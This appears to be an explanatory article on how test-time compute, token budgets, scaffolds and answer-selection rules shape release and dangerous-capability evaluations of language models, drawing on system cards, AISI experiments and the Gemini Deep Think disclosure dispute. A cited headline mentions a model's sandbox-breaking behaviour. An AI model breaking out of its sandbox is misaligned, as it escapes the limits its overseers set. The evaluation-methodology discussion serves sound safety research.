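# How test-time compute and process reward models change what a model's release evaluation measures

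## What a release evaluation is and why compute per task now matters to it

A release evaluation is the set of tests that an AI developer, often with outside testers, runs on a new model before offering it to the public. The models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then produce text, computer code or commands. The developer puts some of the results into tables that compare the model with its rivals, and uses others to decide whether to release the model and with what protections. A model's score now depends heavily on its test-time compute (also called inference compute), which is the computation it uses while working on a task, after its training is over. Readers tend to treat both kinds of result as fixed properties of the model, which was a tolerable simplification only until about 2024.

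### What testers measure, and for whom

Developers publish their results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of whether the model can help make chemical or biological weapons, how far it can do the work of AI researchers, how well it finds and exploits security flaws, how it answers harmful requests, and how it behaves as an agent. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, instead of only writing answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also has sections on health advice, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and obedience to restrictions.

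Some of these tests measure what a model can do at its best, and others measure how it tends to behave. Compute per task matters most for the capability tests, but it also affects the behaviour tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra withstood simulated attackers who tried to talk it into giving harmful help. The result depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, because OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them.

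Companies do most testing internally, as Kumari noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, but outsiders get early access to some models. Three outside bodies tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They were the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI); METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete; and the evaluator Frontier Design.

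The public mostly sees the benchmark tables. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 (the same model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards) scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of programming tasks, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A buyer will read these scores as a ranking.

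For dangerous capabilities, developers define thresholds in words and judge whether the evidence puts a model over them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. In response, the company isolated the model more strictly, encrypted the stored model and monitored everything it does with tools.

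No published number triggers such a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees the numbers rise a little from the last model, and then makes a judgement without stating what higher number would have changed it. Without a stated threshold, nobody can check afterwards whether the same model would have crossed it if tested with ten times the compute.

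### The basic terms

One task can serve to introduce the vocabulary: a model must repair a bug in a computer program.

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of one. A 300-word description of the bug is roughly 400 tokens. A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt. With a budget of one million, the evaluator stops the attempt at the millionth token and marks the bug as unrepaired if the model has not submitted a working repair by then.

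Agents use up a token budget faster than their output suggests. A model keeps no memory between steps, so it has to reread the record of its work at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the record ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 2.5 million. An evaluator who counts the rereading would therefore record about 25 times as many tokens as one who doesn't. Evaluators also disagree on which unit to use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found published limits in output tokens, turns and hours, and had to convert them before comparing them.

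A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it may continue or submit. For the bug, the scaffold runs the commands the model writes and returns the error messages. It may also shorten the record. McFadyen and colleagues used one that replaced earlier turns with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, so a model could keep working even when the full record was too long for it to take in at once.

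Reasoning effort is a developer-provided setting for how much a model thinks before each answer or action. At low effort, a model might patch the line that the error message points to; at high effort, it might trace the fault to its cause in another file. *Behold Mythos!* lists five levels for Claude Fable 5: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The setting can matter more than the choice of model. The agency Digital Applied (2026), reading Anthropic's own figures for a hard set of programming tasks named FrontierCode Diamond, put the Fable 5 family's score at roughly 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5 or 6% at every setting. The 19-point gap between Fable 5's settings is larger than the 4.4-point gap between two companies' flagships in the FrontierSWE table above, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ. More effort does not always improve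 results. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 changed the level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, from max to high.

An evaluator can use more compute on the bug in two ways. Serial scaling puts the compute into one longer attempt, in which the model tries a repair, sees it fail, and continues from what it has learned. Parallel sampling divides the compute among several independent attempts at the same task, such as eight repairs by eight copies of the model that never see each other's work. Some products have parallel sampling built in. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is GPT-5.5 run with a setting that uses parallel compute. OpenAI generally treated GPT-5.5's safety results as a good proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro's, and tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it judged that the setting could change the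 risk.

Eight repairs are of little use without a way to choose among them. A verifier judges candidate answers. It can be a unit test (a short program that checks whether another program gives the right result), a proof checker or a second model. For the bug, the verifier could be the program's existing tests, which each repair either passes or fails.

### From one answer per question to agents that run for days

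For years, evaluators could mostly ignore compute per task. The usual test put a question to a model once and marked the reply. A query to ChatGPT without reasoning cost less than a penny, as estimated in *RL for LLMs*, slides by OpenAI's Noam Brown for a Stanford course. Researchers could use more compute by prompting a model to write out its steps, or by drawing many answers and taking the most common one. This second method, majority voting, raised the score of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, but Brown's slides show the gains levelling off before 100 samples.

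With voting, more samples only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often. If a model reaches the correct answer to a problem in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 40%, a thousand samples will select the wrong answer more reliably than ten. An evaluator could therefore treat extra compute as a one-time bonus that is easy to collect and soon used up.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, ended that. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, to train it to write a long chain of thought before answering, where it could try different strategies and catch its own mistakes. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces OpenAI's chart showing that o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rises both with more training and with more compute at test time. *Implications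 of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes the test-time curve as a constant rise in accuracy with the logarithm of compute, which means that each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points. This trend must eventually level off, since no score can exceed 100%, but while it holds, the compute budget an evaluator chooses determines the model's score.

The working time then grew quickly. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI system that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while scaffolds now keep models running for days or weeks. Agents account for the longest runs. Hindustan Times reports that, in an experiment, Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. Tests have had to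 become longer too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the institute's simulated attack on a computer network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

### What a score belongs to

A score now belongs to a combination: the model, the budget, the rules for submitting answers, and the method of choosing the answer that counts. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, put this formally. They treat the whole inference system as the thing under test, and define its score at budget B as

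G(B) = E[ U<sub>x</sub>( ô<sub>B</sub>(x) ) ]

Here x is a task from the benchmark, ô<sub>B</sub>(x) is the output that the entire procedure returns without using more than B, U<sub>x</sub> is the score for that output, and E is the average over tasks and over the randomness in the procedure. The formula has no separate term for the model, which is part of the procedure that produces ô, together with the prompt, the scaffold, the stopping rule and whatever selects the answer. AISI calls the plot of G against B a capability curve. The definition does not require the curve to rise, and Hariri and colleagues note that some ways of choosing an answer get worse as the number of candidates grows.

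An example with invented numbers shows how much the parts can change a result. Suppose a model has a one-in-four chance of fixing a certain kind of bug on each attempt, attempts are independent, and each one takes 500,000 tokens.

| Budget per attempt | Attempts | What picks the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | 1 | no choice to make | 0% |
| 500,000 tokens | 1 | no choice to make | 25% |
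| 500,000 tokens | 4 | chance | 25% |
| 500,000 tokens | 4 | the program's own tests, if they catch every faulty repair | 68% |
| 500,000 tokens | 4 | the benchmark's answer key | 68% |

The 68% is the probability that at least one of four attempts works, 1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>, which evaluators call pass@k (here with k = 4). Every row is a correct measurement of the same model. An evaluator could report any of them as the model's score, and a reader who saw only the number could not tell which one it was. In a November 2026 post on building safety evaluations, Anthropic recommended that testers document their configurations so that others can reproduce the results, as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

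### Two opposite errors

The error in the first row of the table is that a tight token budget understates capability, because a model that runs out of tokens gets the same zero as one that could never have done the task. This mainly affects long tasks, which use the most tokens and are often the most important for judging danger. The gain from a larger budget varies widely. When McFadyen and colleagues went from typical published budgets to much larger ones, the average gain was about 12 points on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and almost zero on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

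For dangerous capabilities, an evaluation's budget should be compared with what a determined user could spend. Brown's slides say that safety evaluations typically run on less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. These are one researcher's round figures, not a survey of practice, and AISI has used far larger budgets on its hardest tasks. At the launch prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, $100 pays for 12.5 million tokens of reading or 2.5 million of writing. Ten million dollars pays for 100,000 times as much. Developers also have an incentive to test at a small budget, because it gives a less alarming result. The blog mtslive, in *OpenAI Learns to Limbo*, raised that suspicion about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose performance seemed to be still climbing where OpenAI's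 chart stopped. That reading of one chart by eye can support a question about the budget, but it isn't evidence of anyone's motives.

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. A test that uses its own answer key to pick the right answer credits the model with capability that no user will get. This can happen unintentionally. Many test set-ups provide oracle feedback, which means they let a model submit repeatedly, tell it after each submission whether it was right, and stop at the first correct answer. With this feedback, a model that knew nothing could score 100% on four-option multiple-choice questions by trying each option in turn. Real benchmarks are harder to game, but the effect remains. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3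 when it was not.

Whether such credit is false depends on the task. Someone asking a chemistry question has no answer key. An attacker trying to break into a server finds out at once whether the attempt worked, and a programmer with good tests can check results almost as well, so in those fields feedback during the test may match what the user has. Other users can consult an imperfect verifier, such as a process reward model, a model trained to score each step of a solution. If the verifier picks better than chance, their results will fall between the 25% and 68% in the table.

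A single result can contain both errors. If an evaluator stops every attempt at one million tokens and also tells the model whether each answer is right, the token limit lowers the score and the feedback raises it. The evaluator could measure the two effects separately only by doing more runs under other settings.

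## Deciding which use of the model the score should stand for

Before picking a budget, an evaluator needs to decide whose use of the model the score should describe. Most people use the product with its default settings. Some pay for its most expensive mode. A few, such as a criminal group or a state, may build their own scaffold around the model and spend thousands of dollars on a single task.

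### Three users and the budgets they imply

The ordinary user often doesn't get a company's best model. Google runs AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, on its Flash models, which cost less and respond faster than its flagships. When Google added its newest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to AI Mode in October 2026, only paying subscribers could select it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*. To measure what the ordinary user gets, an evaluator should test the product with the default model, the default reasoning effort and one answer per question. That score is the right one for judging how useful the product is in everyday use, or how often it gives false health advice to people who never open the settings menu. It is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, because anyone who wants to misuse it will start by turning the settings up.

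The scores in published benchmark tables usually apply to customers who buy an expensive mode. The comparison accompanying Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists Google's own models at the "high" thinking setting, Anthropic's at "max" and OpenAI's at "xhigh". A customer who chooses a model from that table and runs it at default effort is using a setting that Google didn't compare. Scores also depend on the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line test, Google listed OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.7% in a standard scaffold and 77.3% in OpenAI's own. A company that builds the model into its own software can't assume it will get the higher score.

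For the well-resourced actor, the budget should come from a threat model, an account of who might cause a particular harm and how. In Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks, the actor varies with the harm. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies to help for "low to medium resourced actors", while most of its scenarios for AI research involve well-resourced ones. The same model may therefore need a small budget in one test and a very large one in another.

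How much a user can spend on each task depends on how many tasks they need done, as well as on their wealth. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that some people who misuse a model need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information about a weapon. They can spend far more on each task than a business that has to run the model thousands of times a day.

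The score of the most expensive mode on sale shows only what this actor could get by buying that mode and using it as sold. The actor could also run it many times, combine it with other tools, or build something better suited to the task. Evaluators may still want to use the mode as a stand-in for the actor because it is easy to run and its maker has already tuned it. Using a high-compute score to estimate what customers will get causes the opposite error, an overestimate, because a result that took $1,000 of compute doesn't describe what a $20 monthly subscription provides.

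### Gemini 3 Deep Think

A dispute in February 2026 was about this choice. Deep Think is a Google mode that uses extra compute on hard problems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google's equivalent of a system card, describes it as "an optional setting" that improves problem-solving at inference time. In February, Google released an upgraded version to Ultra subscribers and selected developers. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The announcement contained no safety results, and Google published no model card for the upgrade that day.

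*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by thezvi, reproduces a post in which Nathan Calvin, one of the critics, wrote that given the jump in capabilities it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one". Calvin was concerned about incentives, because companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny and a company that publishes nothing might escape it.

In 2024 Google promised at an international summit to report its models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, and British lawmakers accused it of breaking the promise, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

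There was also a technical reason to want a card, since an earlier version of this high-compute mode had already forced Google to take a closer look. The earlier version, from the Gemini 2.5 generation, had its own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). That version reached the company's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical level too, although Google DeepMind later concluded that it had not.

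After a correction from the company, thezvi reports that Google said the upgrade did not trigger the framework's requirements. Google also said it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them shortly.

Noam Brown of OpenAI, a competitor of Google, thought the critics were missing the point. He argued that a model's intelligence now depends on inference compute, so anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more of it could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's. In his view, the base model's evaluation should therefore have covered high-compute use from the start, for example by estimating what $1,000 of inference with a very good scaffold could achieve. If that were normal practice, Brown said, releasing Deep Think would probably change little for safety, except that casual users could get a good scaffold more easily.

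thezvi replied that Google had fallen short either way. If outsiders could already build an equally good scaffold, then Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one when it released that model, and other companies should do the same with theirs. If Google's scaffold was appreciably better than anything outsiders had, it needed its own tests. He also thought Brown's exception for casual users was larger than it sounded. Much of the cost of using more inference compute lies in working out how to use it well. Once a company sells the finished mode, someone with $1,000 can buy $1,000 of well-used compute without doing any of that work.

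Both assumed that the upgraded Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, but it didn't. About a week later, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* called this model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. Google's score tables for the new model and for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* share some benchmarks, so readers can separate the gain from the new model from the gain from the mode.

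| Benchmark, without tools | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.0% | 80.5% | 81.5% |

On ARC-AGI-2, the new model accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points gained, and Deep Think for the other 7.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, the new model accounts for 6.9 of 10.9 points. The split is approximate because Google ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at its "high" setting, which already uses a lot of thinking. Still, most of the apparent effect of extra compute came from a better model.

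This weakens Brown's defence of the release, though not his general argument. Outsiders could not have built a scaffold around Gemini 3.1 Pro before Google offered it, and a high-compute evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro would have tested the wrong model. Google's first position is also hard to accept. Google's own rule requires a further risk assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and a score that more than doubles on a reasoning test looks like a material increase.

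Google did carry out that assessment. Google DeepMind wrote in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro that it had run a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode" and that the model had reached none of the critical levels. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks scored relative to human experts, the model in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Google has kept this combined format. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page listed a card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but none for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

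Google reported in the card that it tested Deep Think mode, but gave no token budget, dollar amount or number of attempts for these results. For most of the risks, it reported only the Deep Think result, so a reader can't tell how much the mode contributed.

Cybersecurity is the exception. Google tested the model with and without Deep Think and found that, after accounting for inference cost, the model did considerably worse with the mode on. Even at high levels of inference, the mode showed no sign of greater capability. Google didn't explain why. An evaluator therefore can't find a model's best performance simply by choosing the most expensive setting, and has to try other ways of spending the same money.

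### What the expensive modes do and what their makers disclose

One of the main ways companies sell additional test-time compute is through a reasoning-effort setting, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.5, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. VentureBeat's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro first impressions* described Gemini 3.1 Pro as a lightweight Deep Think because it has low, medium and high settings.

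The other form is built-in parallel sampling. Techzine's *Google launches Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for complex AI reasoning tasks* explains that Deep Think sets multiple agents to work in parallel on one question, and that xAI's Grok 4 Heavy does the same. GPT-5.5 Pro is another example. Such a mode costs roughly as much as all its parallel attempts combined, so companies have tended to reserve it for expensive plans. Deep Think required a $250 monthly subscription when it launched in August 2025. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that the Ultra plan started at $100 by October 2026.

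Makers disclose little beyond this. Google's product page for Gemini 3.1 Deep Think gives benchmark scores and examples of scientists using the mode, but not how many attempts it makes, how long each may run, or how it turns them into one answer. Without those details, an outside tester can't reproduce the mode with a scaffold, as Brown's argument assumes outsiders can. The tester can only buy access to the mode and evaluate it as sold.

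The product's name may not identify the configuration either. Google's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came from a version of Deep Think that took hours to work on the problems. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that the version sold to subscribers was much faster and, by Google's account, reached bronze-medal level. Google gave the gold-level model only to a select group of mathematicians and researchers.

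Prices per token don't show how much compute a model uses. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, one fifth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yet the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that Argon cost 60% as much per task for the same overall score, as reported in Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Argon must therefore have used about three times as many tokens per task, assuming a similar mix of reading and writing. Google said it would double the price after 30 November 2026. The same task would then cost about 20% more on Argon than on Astra.

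The models' maximum response lengths also differ. Argon can produce 1 million tokens in one response and Astra can produce 128,000, so a full-length response would cost $10 on Argon at its launch price and $6.40 on Astra. Comparing the two at "maximum" therefore means comparing them on different budgets.

### Why use becomes more intensive after release

A developer tests a model over a few weeks, but people may use it for years, and they tend to use more compute with it over time. Companies build new modes around models they have already released. Users develop better scaffolds, which let a model work for longer before it gets stuck. People also learn which problems are worth the extra compute. Ord notes that a user can spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one, whereas training a larger model raises the cost of every query.

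Prices are also falling, so the same money buys more work each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 each year. Its main example is FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems, and in December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over the eight months. At a constant rate, that is about fivefold in a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

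The difference between a fivefold and a tenfold yearly fall in costs compounds. Epoch AI imagines a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it. After two years, the task would cost $2,000 at the slower rate and $500 at the faster one. Epoch AI cautions that benchmark data may exaggerate the fall. Companies make many cheap models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's output, and such models do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Epoch AI also thinks the decline may slow, since very small models probably can't acquire strong general abilities.

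These figures also track the price of a fixed capability rather than a fixed model. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and more efficient software, which can make an existing model cheaper to run. Another part comes from newer models that need fewer or cheaper tokens, as in the FrontierMath example. The tested model's price may therefore fall by less than a factor of 5 a year, even while the capability that worried its evaluators becomes cheap in other models.

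### Whether high inference costs last

Epoch AI produced its estimate in reply to Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, who expects inference to remain a heavy cost. As Epoch AI summarises his argument, reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, and users have to pay for those longer outputs every time they want the benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but not the cost of inference.

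Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve a model. His evidence is OpenAI's chart of o1's AIME scores, described above, in which 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the second slope is roughly half the first, matching the 60-point gain would take two factors of 100, or 10,000 times more training. This estimate depends on how one reads the chart, since using 33 points per factor of 100 instead of rounding to half the slope gives a figure closer to 4,000.

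Epoch AI accepts much of this. It agrees that inference is often the more efficient use of compute for tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning makes new tasks solvable largely through longer outputs. It objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, that the chart has few data points, and that training methods have probably improved since o1. In one study it cites, a better reinforcement learning method achieved more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale. Its main objection is that the high cost doesn't last. Ord compared models that were each the most advanced available at their release, so he missed how cheap their abilities later became.

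The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ord is mostly describing the newest capabilities, which may stay expensive with each new generation. Epoch AI is describing what happens to a capability once someone has reached it. Ord himself writes of "an initial period" in which AI systems that match human workers might cost more than those workers. Neither has strong data. Ord's ratio depends on slopes read from a few charts, and Epoch AI calls its trend very rough.

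The disagreement matters most to an evaluator when a dangerous result appears only at a high budget. A developer might reason that few people would pay $50,000 for one attempt, and on Ord's view that cost is a real obstacle at release. On Epoch AI's figures, the same attempt would cost $5,000 to $10,000 within a year. An evaluator who wants a test to represent what an actor could do with $1,000 a year after release should therefore spend $5,000 to $10,000 per task now. This only approximates what the next year's cheaper tools could do, since the current model will fail some tasks at any price.

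## Setting the token budget and finding where the score stops rising

At Claude Fable 5.2's launch price, $5,000 per task pays for the model to read 625 million tokens. Few tasks need that many. A model may solve a problem in its first 100,000 tokens, or reach a point where more tokens stop changing the result. To find that point, an evaluator has to measure how the score changes as the budget grows, as AISI did for seven benchmarks in June 2026.

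### AISI's experiment

McFadyen and colleagues ran the main experiment on six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each model took five benchmarks: TerminalBench 2.0 (tasks at a command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real programs), FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The researchers added earlier results from two of AISI's own cybersecurity tests. Ten models had done a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden string of text. Five had attempted The Last Ones, the 20-hour, 32-step simulated network attack mentioned earlier.

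The cap on each attempt ranged from 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. In the main experiment, all models worked in the same simple scaffold at high reasoning effort, with at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning before each action. The scaffold used context compaction, the summarising of long records described earlier. The models could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the attempt if it judged three or more consecutive submissions equivalent. Each model made five attempts at each task with oracle feedback and five without.

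The researchers did not need to repeat the test at every budget. For each attempt i they recorded its best score, s<sub>i</sub>, and the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score, κ<sub>i</sub>. The score at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = (1/N) Σ s<sub>i</sub> · 1(κ<sub>i</sub> ≤ t)

where N is the number of attempts and the last term is 1 if the model had reached its best score by t tokens and 0 if it had not. Suppose that three of four attempts succeed, after 400,000, 2 million and 7 million tokens. The score is 25% at a budget of 1 million, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. One set of expensive runs therefore gives the results for all smaller budgets free of charge. The method assumes that a model works the same way under a small cap as under a large one, which may not hold if the scaffold tells the model how many tokens it has left.

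The table gives the average gain between the budget that published evaluations typically use and AISI's cap. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. Where the typical budget is a range, the count starts from the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | AISI's cap | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
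| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 932,000 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 473,000 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The error ranges are nearly as large as the gains. They probably describe the spread among the six models, which would mean that some models gained more than 20 points on FrontierMath and others almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems.

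TerminalBench's score gain was small mainly because its token budget rose by only 37%, from 7.3 million to 10 million. Per tenfold increase in budget, it gained more than Humanity's Last Exam, where the budget rose 78-fold. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench barely changed, either in total or per tenfold increase.

The typical budgets are estimates. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for these benchmarks and found that 69% gave no token budget and 77% gave no time limit. The limits they found for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench counted only the tokens a model writes, while AISI's caps also count those it reads.

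### Two AISI figures for the same software tasks

In July, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This seems to contradict the table, since the June gains on the same benchmarks were 1.3 and 0.3 points.

The two results cover different token ranges. On SWE-Bench Pro the ranges don't overlap, since the July comparison stops at 10 million tokens and the June one starts at 16 million. On TerminalBench they overlap only from 7.3 to 10 million. A curve that rises steeply up to a few million tokens and then levels off would produce both results.

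Which starting point is fairer depends on how other evaluators run the test. TerminalBench limits each task by time, and the researchers used their own runs to convert those limits to tokens. The 7.3 million figure comes from the longest limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. A standard evaluation therefore stops closer to 1 million tokens on most TerminalBench tasks, and the July figure is the better guide to what it misses. On SWE-Bench Pro, limits range from 50 to 250 turns. An evaluator who already allows 250 turns has little to gain from a larger budget, but one who allows 50 is probably missing a good deal.

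AISI did not say whether its 25% increase is relative or in percentage points. The six models averaged about 66% on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, so their average at 1 million would be about 53% if the increase is relative and 41% if it is in percentage points. A reader would need to check which AISI meant before quoting the figure.

### Testing whether the score has stopped rising

To judge whether a budget was large enough, McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast the score was still growing at the cap:

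g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log<sub>10</sub>(2)

Here y is the score at a given budget. Dividing by log<sub>10</sub>(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from the last doubling into g, the gain per tenfold increase in budget. If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 42% at 10 million, g is 2 / 0.301, or 6.6 points. The researchers call growth weak when g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

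By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the older models Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, had both stopped improving. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview probably stopped because it had already completed most of the steps.

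The threshold of 1 point is a convention, and on a small benchmark a single attempt can decide whether a curve counts as flat or rising. SWE-Bench Pro had 500 attempts per model in each feedback condition, so 0.3 points is one and a half attempts. The curve counts as flat with one success in the second half of the budget and as rising with two. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts, one late success gives a g of 5.5. Having no late successes in 60 attempts is also weak evidence that the curve is flat, because the 95% upper bound on the true gain over the last doubling is still 5 points. An evaluator should therefore report the number of late successes next to g.

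METR (2026) argues that if the score is still rising at the largest budget the evaluator can afford, a score at fixed spending is not a satisfactory measure, and that evaluators can report the rate of return instead. This rate has two common forms. Under log-linear scaling, which o1's scores followed, the rate is g. Under log-log scaling, each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the score by the same factor, and the evaluator reports an elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1, ten times the spending multiplies the score by 10<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.26, so a model at 40% would rise to about 50%.

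A token budget large enough for one model may be too small for its successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared models by release period in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* and found that performance levelled off at some number of tokens in every period, but that this number grew over time. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the plateau test for each new model.

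### What late successes cost

AISI had found many late successes three months earlier, in cybersecurity tests it ran with Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each organisation ran models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private test set. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI warned that it had run too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution to the gain from the model's.

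Individual attempts were cheap. On AISI's tasks they cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 on easier tasks, up to $20 on most of the harder ones, and close to $100 on a few. Repetition makes testing expensive, since at $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model. Attempts with newer models can cost much more. At Fable 5.2's launch price, an attempt that used all 50 million tokens would cost at least $400 before any discount for text that the model rereads.

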